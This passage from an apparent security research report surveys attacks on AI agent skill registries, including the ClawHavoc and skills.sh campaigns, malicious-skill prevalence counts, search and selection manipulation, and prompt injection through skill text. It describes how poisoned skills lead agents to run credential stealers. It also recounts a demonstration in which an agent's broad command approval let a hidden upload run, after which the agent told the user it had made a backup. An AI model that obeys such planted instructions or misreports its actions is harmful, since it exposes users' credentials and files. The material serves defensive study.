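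Bhardwaj names four kinds of attacker: malicious authors, people who compromise a registry, people who poison a dependency, and insiders. He assigns them six classes of attack, but limits insiders to data theft, privilege escalation and prompt injection. The edit in the invented payments example, which turns an emergency exception into an everyday rule, fits those three classes poorly. It steals no data, and it isn't privilege escalation by Bhardwaj's definition because the skill already had permission to use the emergency key. Prompt injection comes closest, but the altered text contains no hostile command.

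The model's "perfect sandbox" assumption is that a correctly built sandbox confines a skill to its permitted resources. Such a sandbox would still allow the edited payments skill to run. Bhardwaj describes permissions by resource type and level (none, read, write or administer), and the skill needs the same resources at the same levels before and after the edit.

### Two risk lists and their omissions

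OWASP's ranked list of ten risks rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical. Those two entries describe lookalike names, mass uploads, stolen maintainer accounts and poisoned packages. The list rates harmful or missing updates as a medium risk.

The MAESTRO framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sorts threats to AI agents into seven layers. Huang (2026) applied it to OpenClaw in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, which includes a brief entry called Skill Registry Poisoning (AE-003). According to the entry, attackers may submit malicious skills to ClawHub, and users who install them could run harmful code or lose data. Huang recommends review before publication, signing, scanning and installing only from trusted sources.

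Huang rates AE-003 as medium and code injection through a loaded skill as critical, without explaining the difference. The gap is odd because a registry is an obvious way for a malicious skill to reach the agent, and Huang gave the medium rating after the ClawHavoc campaign had begun. Huang also leads OWASP's skills project, so agreement between the two documents should not count as independent confirmation.

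| Position | Li and colleagues | Bhardwaj | OWASP | AE-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside publisher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief of a maintainer's account | Yes | Only as a general power to alter skills | Yes | No |
| Insider with merge rights | No | Yes | No | No |
| Controller of the registry | No | Yes | Named, but without a scenario | No |
| Controller of a dependency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; Huang covers plugin dependencies separately |
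| Controller of a linked page | Yes | No | No scenario for changed instructions | No |

All four cover the outside publisher, which makes sense because most known cases come from public registries. Zhao and colleagues restrict their threat model to this attacker, and OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* has ClawHub as its marketplace. But the outside publisher is probably the least important of these attackers to an institution that writes its own skills.

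Private registries appear in these works mainly as a defence. OWASP recommends internal mirrors that hold only approved skills, but does not describe an attack on the mirror. In its closest scenario, a developer leaves the organisation but a skill they installed stays active with their credentials. This is an oversight, though an attacker could use the forgotten skill. Bhardwaj mentions private skills in his definition of dependency confusion and includes insiders among the possible attackers, but does not discuss how an institution reviews or approves changes.

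Theft of procedures also receives little attention. Bhardwaj's attacker can intercept a skill, but his data-theft class covers API keys, conversations and similar material that a skill might expose. Neither risk list includes an outsider who only copies an institution's procedures. An institution would need to add that attacker to any of these models.

### Which attacks are new?

Many attacks on skills are already used against software packages. Attackers can use lookalike names, stolen accounts, dependency confusion and unpinned versions to exploit the way software finds and updates a component, whether it contains code or prose. Li and colleagues compare today's skill marketplaces to npm and PyPI in their early years. Institutions that already defend their software packages against these attacks can apply much of that experience to skills.

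Invented dependency names are a partial exception. The attacker registers a package in the usual way, but under a name that a model made up by mistake. A programmer who typed a nonexistent name would probably see an error and correct it, but a skill can preserve the mistake for months. Agents will keep trying the same command, which will succeed once the attacker has registered the name.

MCP tools share some of these weaknesses. Li and colleagues note that many people install MCP servers directly from code repositories, without mandatory review, and that some servers run with the user's own access to the computer. A tool's provider can also change it after a user has approved it, which is known as a rug pull. MCP's typed parameters don't prevent every attack through text, because a model still reads the tools' descriptions. Bhardwaj cites two studies of attackers poisoning MCP tools.

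Li and colleagues regard MCP's typed parameters as a partial barrier between instructions and data, whereas a skill's prose can control a whole task, including when the agent asks a person for approval. They therefore rate skills as more exposed than MCP, both in how well instructions are separated from data and in how much trust a user grants at installation.

Some attacks work only because an agent reads and follows prose. They include hostile instructions in a skill or on a linked page, false entries in an agent's memory files, and messages that spread instructions from one agent to another. Li and colleagues observe that an attacker can redirect an agent by adding a sentence to a text file. Deleting a few words can also be enough, as in the payments example. Such an edit contains little that tools for finding malicious packages could detect.

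### The positions applied to the payments skill

The skill has no linked page, so the script on line 6, which checks for a recorded approval, is assumed in the table to use an outside package. None of these attackers can change the rules that PayVault, the credential store, enforces itself.

| Position | Possible attack | What the attacker still cannot do | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
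| Outside publisher | Publish a public skill with the same name and wait for the company's agents to fetch it | Edit the company's file | A skill with the right name is the right skill |
| Thief of a maintainer's account | Remove the emergency condition from line 5 in a routine update | Edit skills outside the account's rights, or supply a second reviewer's approval | The update comes from the person named on it |
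| Insider with merge rights | Make the same edit and explain it as a remedy for slow approvers | Keep their name out of the repository's normal history | People with merge rights use them for the company |
| Controller of the registry | Send agents an altered line 5 while the reviewed copy stays intact | Forge the payments team's signature, if the team signs the skill | Agents receive what reviewers approved |
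| Controller of a dependency | Change the package so that the script reports an approval that does not exist | Edit the seven lines of the skill | The reviewed files contain everything the agent relies on |

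## What attacks have been found in public registries?

Attackers have used public skill registries mainly to spread malware that steals passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. In ClawHavoc, one of the two best-documented campaigns, a few accounts uploaded hundreds of fake skills to ClawHub in early 2026. In the other, on skills.sh in July 2026, someone copied genuine skills and added harmful instructions only after people had started installing the copies.

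Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.1% to about 12%, largely because researchers count different things. Many of the figures come from companies that sell security products and benefit when the problem looks serious. The figures may still be accurate, and some of these companies publish enough detail for others to check them.

### ClawHavoc

The first malicious skill in the campaign appeared on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. A few more followed, and on 31 January seven accounts began uploading in bulk. They published 386 skills, 354 of them from one account.

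The security company Koi (2026) exposed and named the campaign on 1 February. One of its researchers, Oren Yomtov, had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked its findings himself. They identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign because these used nearly identical tactics.

The fake skills posed as tools that OpenClaw users were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, and 34 Polymarket bots. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, so a typing error could lead a user to malware. A further 28 posed as automatic updaters, and 17 were for Google Workspace, which might have appealed to office workers. Koi's categories add up to 345, ten more than its total for the campaign, so some of these numbers must overlap or be slightly off.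 The attackers uploaded many of the skills repeatedly, adding a different random ending to the same name each time.

Each skill came with professional-looking documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long, which Antiy CERT suspects the attackers generated with AI. The prerequisites section listed a helper program as required for the skill to work. Windows users were to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run what was inside. The password kept antivirus programs from inspecting the contents. Mac users were to copy a command from a web page into their terminal, and the command fetched a program from the attackers' server.

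Security researchers call this technique ClickFix. Victims run the malware themselves, believing it is a repair or a required step, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Koi and Antiy CERT both describe instructions for a person to carry out, but an agent with permission to run commands could have followed many of them too. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that many skills had the harmful text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, and that the team found its first example within minutes.

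Koi and Antiy CERT identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, but OpenSourceMalware thought it was probably a new strain of NovaStealer. The program showed a fake prompt for the user's system password, then collected saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, documents, server login keys, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

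Koi found six malicious skills outside the main campaign. Three relied on a fake authentication tool. Two contained working code for searching Polymarket, plus one line that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. The last was a weather skill that read OpenClaw's settings file, where users keep their keys for paid AI services, and sent the contents to an outside address. The Polymarket and weather skills carried the attack in their code, whereas the main campaign relied on the skills' text.

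Nobody has established how many people ClawHavoc harmed. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads for the busiest account. Antiy CERT found 60 packages from another account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Some of those downloads probably came from researchers or automated programs, and a person who downloaded a skill did not necessarily install the "helper". Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Neither figure appears in the accounts by Koi, Antiy CERT or OpenSourceMalware, so both remain uncorroborated.

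Tencent also states that the ClawHavoc attackers used 12 compromised publisher accounts. Antiy CERT attributes the same number of malicious skills to 12 accounts, but says the attackers registered as ClawHub developers. Antiy CERT's version seems more likely, because anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish, so the attackers had little reason to steal accounts.

### How ClawHub responded

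ClawHub was slow to respond at first. OpenSourceMalware contacted its administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times by email and social media. When Steinberger replied, most of the skills were still in the project's public repository. According to Antiy CERT, an advisory on 3 February announced that the maintainers had removed the reported skills by hand. But new copies kept appearing. The company Snyk reports in *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* that it found a fake version of ClawHub's own tool. The registry removed it that day, but a variant with nearly 100 installs was still available.

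Steinberger then let signed-in users report skills. ClawHub hides a skill after more than three people report it, according to documentation quoted by The Hacker News. Antiy CERT called the measure necessary but far from sufficient, and compared ClawHub with mobile app stores, which took years to build automated analysis, spot checks and teams to handle reports. ClawHub later added automated checks with VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, and its own tool, ClawScan. In June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA to screen skills.

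Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that these checks had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders and used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged, with a new server and a different data-stealing program. A third delivered Atomic Stealer from the original campaign's server, which was still running more than three months after Koi had exposed it. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

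The remaining two skills installed no malware. One gave financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, it made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the author's website and use the author's referral links. The author could change the recommendations without editing the skill. The other had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared wallet so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand.

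Attacks in an institution's own registry will probably look more like these two cases than like the fake installers. In both, the agent did ordinary things that it already had permission to do, and the harm came from instructions that served someone else's interests. The same is true of the altered payments skill in the earlier example.

### Why the counts for ClawHavoc differ

Reports on ClawHub from February 2026 give totals of 341, 386, 472, 824 and 1,184 malicious or high-risk skills. The largest total predates two of the smaller ones, so the figures don't show a campaign that kept growing.

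| Date | Source | Number | What the number covers | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | Malicious skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit | 2,857 |
| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Skills from seven accounts | Not given |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's whole history, including removed ones | Not given |
| 9 February | SlowMist | 472 | Entries that its tracking system rated high-risk | Not given |
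| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Malicious skills that Koi had found so far | Over 10,700 |

The figure of 1,184 is higher mainly because Antiy CERT searched the registry's history and counted packages that ClawHub had already deleted. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, about 90%. One of these accounts, with 390 packages, doesn't appear in OpenSourceMalware's list, perhaps because it was active after the list was made or because OpenSourceMalware missed it. OpenSourceMalware's total slightly overcounts malicious skills because it includes a Tesla tool that the same report marks as harmless so far.

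SlowMist, a blockchain security company, reported the 472 entries on 9 February, according to BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning*. An automated system flagged these entries, which is a looser standard than Koi's checked findings. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February, reports only "hundreds" of actively malicious skills, which fits any of the smaller totals.

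Only Koi reports the total number of skills from which it counted malicious ones. Antiy CERT reports that ClawHub held 3,498 skills after a large clean-up, but most of the 1,184 malicious packages Antiy counted were no longer among them. Between Koi's two reports, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but ClawHub almost quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%.

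*SkillGate* (2026) gives the 1,184 packages as roughly 20% of listed skills. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), citing Cisco, gives over 800 skills and also calls that roughly 20% of the registry. The two numbers can't both be a fifth of the same registry, and 824 out of 10,700 is only about 8%. The 20% figure probably combines a count from one date with a registry size from another. Unit 42 also cites a figure of about 17% from the antivirus company Bitdefender, but that is a share of the skills Bitdefender analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks.

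### The skills.sh campaign

The attacker on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, took more time. Listings on skills.sh link to code repositories that their authors control. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from public records. (Zenity sells security products for AI agents.) The campaign targeted users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

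On 2 July 2026, the attacker registered a domain and a GitHub organisation with names almost identical to Paperclip's, and copied the project's entire source code, including its skills. By 5 July, skills.sh showed installs of the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals. The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July but didn't change the skills until 11 July, when a harmful setup guide appeared in seven places. That day, the leading copied skill ranked eighth on the registry's trending list. Zenity noticed the campaign on 1 August while testing a large batch of skills for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

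The attack used progressive disclosure, the staged loading of a skill's files. Each main skill file described a legitimate task and told the agent to open the setup guide only if Paperclip wasn't installed or running. The guide told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. It described this as the supported procedure and warned against the genuine package. Other skills in the family referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, so an agent could start with a harmless planning skill and reach the malicious guide two steps later. A reviewer who read only the first file would have found nothing wrong. Yahoo's skills also lead from one to the next, so a reviewer there would have to follow the whole chain to catch such an edit.

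In ClawHavoc, a person usually had to paste a command or open an archive, but in this attack the agent could do every step itself. The downloaded program searched more than 100 file locations for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, tokens for publishing software packages, and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent what it found to the attacker and then deleted itself.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the Python package registry, one on 13 July and the other on 20 July. Security researchers found the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks, even though they delivered a similar data-stealing program and appeared on a public list of popular skills. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference suggests that defenders watched PyPI much more closely than skills.sh.

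By 2 August the family's install counters added up to more than 1.7 million. Many news reports led with this total, which combines several skills from one repository, so a person who installed all of them would be counted once for each skill. Individual skills had counters near 300,000, but the number of people was probably well below that, since one person may install a skill on several machines or many times on the same one. The skills were clean before 11 July, and some installs may date from then. Zenity says it doesn't know the number of unique victims.

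The attacker may also have inflated the install counter. On 5 July, one skill showed 2,264 installs, although the repository was only three days old and copied a better-known project. Zenity reports no evidence of inflation.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Zenity presented the research at the Black Hat security conference. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty entries apparently reserved for later attacks.

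Other incidents are known in less detail. In one, a skill named "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked developers and their agents into running malicious installation steps. Ou and colleagues mention this incident, which CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, summarised in June 2026.

### How common are malicious skills?

The largest surveys find malicious content in fewer than one skill in a hundred. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious after observing their behaviour, a rate of 0.16%. The paper labelled 632 vulnerabilities in the malicious skills, an average of about four each, so most of the attackers had combined several techniques.

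Yang and colleagues later rechecked all 157 skills because they needed reliable examples for testing scanners. They upheld 95 as malicious and judged 34 to be benign. The other 28 were either harmful without any sign of bad intent or too ambiguous to classify. Their labels lower the rate to about 0.1%. Their review could only lower the count, because they had no reason to look for malicious skills among the other 98,223.

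*MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills from seven registries. A detection program flagged 620, two authors examined each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, or roughly 0.3% of all the skills, and found some in every registry. Of these, 262 were previously unreported and came from three registries that already advertised security checks.

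ClawHub alone has a higher rate. Zhao and colleagues analysed 66,157 skills from a snapshot of 20 April 2026. Their program flagged 2,473 candidates, and testing and manual review confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.9% of all the skills. A few publishers accounted for most of them. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all with a warning label, so a survey done then would have missed nearly all of them.

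Two smaller studies found rates of about 2%. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper, judged 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills "likely malicious". Its examples include a skill that collected credit card details and made purchases on its own, and one that used multiple accounts to manipulate Reddit votes. The Reddit skill would mainly harm other Reddit users, so a study that looked only for harm to the installer might not count it.

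The most widely quoted survey is by Snyk (2026), which sells security scanners. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh as of 5 February, a few days after ClawHavoc began. It reported at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills (36.8%), at least one critical flaw in 534 (13.4%), and malicious payloads, confirmed by human review, in 76 (1.9%).

Snyk's article reports that 1,467 skills had flaws of any kind, including carelessly stored keys, and that the rate of prompt injection across ClawHub was 2.6%. Its headline instead announces 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills. Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is the better figure to cite for their prevalence.

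Even the count of 76 is uncertain. The accompanying *Technical Report* (2026) says that it came from a historical copy of ClawHub, and that the team didn't have time to review everything its detectors had flagged. The true number was therefore probably higher. But the team also counted each republished copy of a skill separately, which raises the total.

By October 2026, VirusTotal had analysed far more skills than Snyk, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submissions. That figure counts all the skills examined, not just the malicious ones. The submissions are not a random sample of any registry, since people may send in the files that worry them.

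| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi (sells security products) | 2,857 on ClawHub, February | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk (sells security products) | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh, February | Any flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Snyk (sells security products) | The same | Critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk (sells security products) | The same | Confirmed malicious | 76 (1.9%) |
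| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub, April | Confirmed malicious | 627 (0.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | Confirmed malicious | 400 (about 0.3%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 in public registries | Confirmed malicious | 157 (0.16%) |
| Yang and colleagues | The same 157 | Malicious on review | 95 (about 0.1% of 98,380) |

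### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

The largest gaps in the table come from differing definitions. Yang and colleagues classify skills by intent and harm. A malicious skill shows an intent to compromise its user. A risky skill has a legitimate purpose but could still cause damage, for example because a careless author made it print an access token to the screen. A skill is suspicious if a reviewer can't tell what the author intended, for example because it contains unexplained hidden instructions.

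If a skill tells the agent to download a program from an unfamiliar GitHub account, Snyk's rules treat the download as a critical issue, whatever the program does. Yang and colleagues would call the skill malicious if the program stole passwords, but might call it benign if the program were a genuine tool by a little-known author. Snyk's 13.4% can therefore include skills that nobody counts as malicious.

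Some of Snyk's lesser categories describe what a skill is for. Snyk flags skills that read web pages or other outside content (17.7% of ClawHub), because an attacker could plant instructions there, and skills with direct access to money (8.7%). Both are worth checking before installing a skill, but neither is evidence of an attack. A private registry would probably score badly on these categories. The payments skill in the earlier example would raise a warning even in its original, legitimate form, because it releases software that moves money.

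The highest rates come from automatic scanners. Yang and colleagues collected the scan reports that ClawHub publishes for about 84,000 skills. NVIDIA's scanner reported at least one high-risk finding in 50.4% of the skills, and Tencent's did in 28.0%. NVIDIA's scanner cannot have found real attacks in half of ClawHub, because manual reviews found them in only about 1% of skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of the scanners on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed about whether to flag 23,702 of them (38%).

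Copies also distort the counts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and attributes them to a few large campaigns. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. Counting every copy is useful for estimating how likely a search is to turn up malware, but 148 is the better estimate of how many different attacks exist.

The attacks are less varied than their totals might suggest. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of its real examples are familiar supply-chain attacks in a new setting. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 skills that hid a harmful payload behind an innocent description. The dominant goals were stealing credentials and installing malware, with malware installers making up 41% of the skills.

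These rates don't measure a user's risk, because people install some skills far more often than others. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads. ClawHavoc added hundreds of listings, but many had few downloads. For example, OpenSourceMalware found more than 60 copies of the fake YouTube tools, with just over 400 downloads in total. The skills.sh campaign's handful of listings would barely change a prevalence rate, but their counters passed 1.7 million.

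### Do these attacks reach private registries?

All of these campaigns and surveys concern public registries. None of the works cover an institution's private registry, so they can't show whether or how often such registries have been compromised.

Some incidents would probably stay hidden, because an institution might not recognise a small edit as an attack, or might prefer not to publish the details if it did. Such attacks may also still be rare. The skill format is only a year old, and the known attackers mostly wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, which they could get from the public with much less effort than by breaking into a company.

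ClawHavoc's method would be hard to repeat in a private registry because it depended on strangers being able to upload hundreds of skills. The skills.sh method would be easier to repeat there. An institution that had copied the Paperclip skills into its own catalogue on 5 July would have received harmless files, and its reviewers would have been right to approve them. If the catalogue then updated automatically, the institution's engineers would have received the malicious guide six days later.

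The public campaigns could also give attackers access to private registries. The program in the skills.sh campaign searched for the credentials that engineers use to change code repositories, and many private registries are code repositories. If the program ran on the computer of someone with merge rights, the attacker might be able to edit the institution's own skills. Neither Koi nor Zenity reports that anyone has done this. Still, an institution that finds such a program on an engineer's computer should review recent changes to its skills as well as replace the stolen credentials.

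## How does a poisoned skill get chosen and obeyed?

A poisoned skill does harm only after someone finds it, an agent picks it for a task, and the agent follows its instructions. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. Small changes to a skill's wording can raise it in search results and make an agent choose it over an equivalent one. An agent that has loaded a skill often follows harmful instructions in it, though measured rates range from under 10% to over 95%, depending on the model, the instruction and how researchers define success.

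An attacker who publishes a skill from outside an institution has to get it found and chosen, but one who edits the institution's existing deployment skill can skip both steps because agents already use it.

### Search by meaning

Many registries search by meaning as well as by keyword. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The registry compares the query's vector q with each skill's vector s, usually by cosine similarity, (q·s)/(‖q‖‖s‖), which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A skill's author can influence this score by choosing the text from which s is computed.

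Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, measured how much influence this gives an attacker. They copied 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts). In each copy, they changed only SKILL.md, adding a string about 1% as long as the average file. A program built the string piece by piece, keeping the additions that brought the file closest to a target query such as "email". It needed only the embedding model's scores, not access to the model itself.

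With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered copy outscored its original in 86% of cases, and its score was 16% higher on average. When ranked against the 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%.

The 80% figure is less impressive given that a skill placed at random among about 20 competitors would reach the top ten roughly half the time. The top-three result is stronger evidence, since chance would give about 15%. The attack worked best when the program could test its strings against the registry's own embedding model. Strings built in the same way for two other embedding models reached OpenAI's top ten in only about 50% of cases, no better than chance. The added strings in Saha and colleagues' printed examples are disconnected words, which a reviewer who read to the end of the file would probably notice.

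### The ranking formula and popularity

ClawHub doesn't rank by similarity alone. Saha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a score modelled on the registry's own:

S = S_lex + S_vec + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

S_lex increases with matches between the query and the words in a skill's name, S_vec is the similarity score, and the last term increases with popularity. *SDO*, a blog post based on ClawHub's source code as of March 2026, gives the logarithm as natural. On that assumption, a skill with no downloads gets 0.08 × ln 1 = 0, and a skill with 579 downloads gets 0.08 × ln 580, or about 0.51. (A base-ten logarithm would give 0.22.) Saha and colleagues estimated the average of 579 downloads from 3,000 randomly chosen ClawHub skills.

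| Downloads | ln(1 + downloads) | Popularity term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 579 | 6.36 | 0.51 |
| 4,000 | 8.29 | 0.66 |
| 20,000 | 9.90 | 0.79 |

A skill's first downloads raise its score the most. Going from none to 579 adds 0.51, while going from 4,000 to 20,000 adds only 0.13. According to *SDO*, a query that exactly matches a skill's display name adds 1.1, and one that matches its short identifier adds 1.4. A skill would need more than 900,000 downloads to gain 1.1 from popularity, which may help explain why attackers work so hard on lookalike names.

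When the attacker's copy had the average 579 downloads, it beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Saha and colleagues also tested altered copies with no downloads, using the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. These copies won in 94% of cases at launch but only 40% an hour later, once the researchers had counted the downloads the real skills had gained.

The formula may explain why the advantage faded so quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill has a similarity score of 0.4. A 16% improvement adds 0.064. A competitor gains 0.055 from its first download and a total of 0.088 after its second, so two downloads are enough to cancel the benefit of the added text. An attacker with a new skill therefore has a strong reason to raise its download count as well.

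### Faked download counts

At least two security researchers or teams inflated download counts on ClawHub in early 2026. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, raised his own skill's count to over 4,000 by requesting the download repeatedly. The registry didn't limit the requests or check whether they came from the same person. His skill, which contained a deliberately harmless backdoor, became the most downloaded in the registry, and developers in seven countries had installed it by the time he stopped the experiment.

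In March, the identity-security company Silverfort found another way to inflate a skill's download count. By then, ClawHub limited how often one user could add to the count. But according to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, the programmers had left an internal counting function open to the public, and it skipped that limit. Silverfort published an Outlook skill and requested more than 20,000 false downloads, and the skill reached first place in its category. Its script then reported back about 3,900 times in six days, from more than 50 cities and several public companies. Each report marked one run of the skill, and one user can run it many times. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of being told about it by Silverfort.

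The logarithm limits how much a false count can add to a search score, but people still see the full count. O'Reilly told The Stack that ClawHub's interface encouraged users to sort by popularity. Agents may not judge any better. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked Silverfort's skill because it had the highest score, which the attackers had already manipulated.

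Attackers can inflate download counts even after such flaws are fixed. In the npm registry for JavaScript packages, attackers uploaded more than 700 versions of a malicious package, "ambar-src", which passed 50,000 downloads in three days. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes this as a deliberate technique, which relies on ordinary publishing rather than a faulty counter. An institution that copies popular public skills into its own registry should treat the counts as weak evidence of quality and no evidence of safety.

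### How an agent chooses between similar skills

When a search returns several suitable skills, the agent has to choose one. Saha and colleagues offered agents two versions of the same skill, one with an extra sentence in its description. The sentence was an exaggeration of the skill's abilities, an instruction to choose it, a claim that its author updated it often, or an assurance that it was secure. The researchers tested 100 skills with all four kinds of sentence and five realistic requests for each kind, for a total of 2,000 trials per model. Across GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, agents chose the altered version in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

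All four kinds of sentence worked, and the exaggerations and direct instructions worked best. Agents were responding to claims they could not check from the description. The altered skills in the paper's examples also have "-pro" at the end of their names, which may explain part of the effect. The two skills were otherwise equivalent, so the added sentence had as much influence as it could have. When one skill plainly suits a request better, a boast in the other's description should matter less.

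An attacker can get a skill chosen without putting an explicit instruction to choose it in the description, where it would be easy to spot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, studied an attacker who publishes a skill and a reusable prompt, a long template of the kind people copy from prompt marketplaces. (This is a different group from the one that extracted skills by questioning agents.) The attacker writes the prompt and the skill's description to share task terms and technical details that competing descriptions lack. When a user with the skill installed reuses the prompt, the attacker's skill looks like the best match.

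Across eight models and four kinds of task, the attack raised the rate at which agents chose the attacker's skill from 15.2% to 63.5%. Human reviewers blocked the material in 2.9% of their judgements, compared with 91.4% when it openly steered the agent. Wang and colleagues measured only which skill the agent selected and did not test any harmful behaviour afterwards. The attack fails if the user writes the request from scratch, so the threat is narrower than the rise in selection suggests.

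### Search and selection in a private registry

These results carry over to a private registry only in part, depending on how its agents find skills.

| Technique | Registry searched by meaning | Registry searched by keyword | Agent sees every description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text that raises similarity to a query | Applies | Little effect, unless people search for the added words | Does not apply |
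| Faking downloads | Applies if counts affect ranking or users see them | The same | Does not apply |
| Adding claims to a description | Applies when search returns similar skills | The same | Applies |
| Matching a shared prompt to a description | Applies once the skill is installed | The same | Applies |

Yahoo's collection fits the last column because engineers install it whole and staged loading gives the model every description at startup, so an attacker gains nothing from a higher search rank. An attacker could still add one skill's trigger words to another skill's description, which might divert requests to the second skill, much as Yahoo's build-system question accidentally went to the wrong team's skill.

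An institution whose registry searches by meaning is more exposed to this problem, but an attacker needs a way to publish or edit skills there. Popularity could be easy to fake in a small registry that copied ClawHub's formula. The first ten downloads add 0.19 to a skill's ranking score, and the next 90 add only another 0.18. Downloads from a few colleagues' machines could therefore change the order of results.

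A careful institution will also avoid having several skills for the same job, so an agent will rarely choose one skill over another because of an exaggerated description. Avoiding duplicates becomes harder as departments publish their own plugins.

### Why filters for instructions fail on skills

After an agent chooses a skill and loads its body, it has to decide whether to follow the instructions there. A defender can treat any instruction in a web page as suspect, but can't do the same with a skill, because users install skills for their instructions.

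*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains why existing defences against prompt injection are hard to apply to skills. One method, spotlighting, marks outside text with special delimiters or encodes it, so that the model can recognise it as data. Another trains models to rank instructions by their source and to expect none in a tool's output. Other defences look for instructions in incoming data and treat them as a sign of attack. Such a detector might catch a line on a web page that tells the agent to upload a file, but in a skill it would also flag nearly every useful line, because those lines are instructions too.

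Stricter designs set the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, so nothing it reads later can add a step. This works well for requests such as summarising an email. But a skill exists to supply steps the user didn't spell out, so it would be useless if the agent ignored every added step.

A defence for skills therefore has to separate good instructions from bad ones, which may not be distinguishable by wording alone. Schmotz and colleagues give the example of an instruction to back up every presentation to a particular server. The agent should comply if the company approved that server, but otherwise the backup would be document theft. A private institution has an advantage here because it knows which servers it approved and can tell the agent. The agent may still not use that information properly, and the test results are discouraging.

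### The October 2025 demonstration

Within weeks of the format's release, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko showed the weakness in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025). They took a PowerPoint skill published by Anthropic and added a backup step that called a script to upload the finished presentation to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide.

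Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands while it edited the file, and the researchers chose to allow them without being asked again. That approval also covered the malicious script, which was run as a Python command. The upload ran without another permission request, and the agent told the user it had made a backup.

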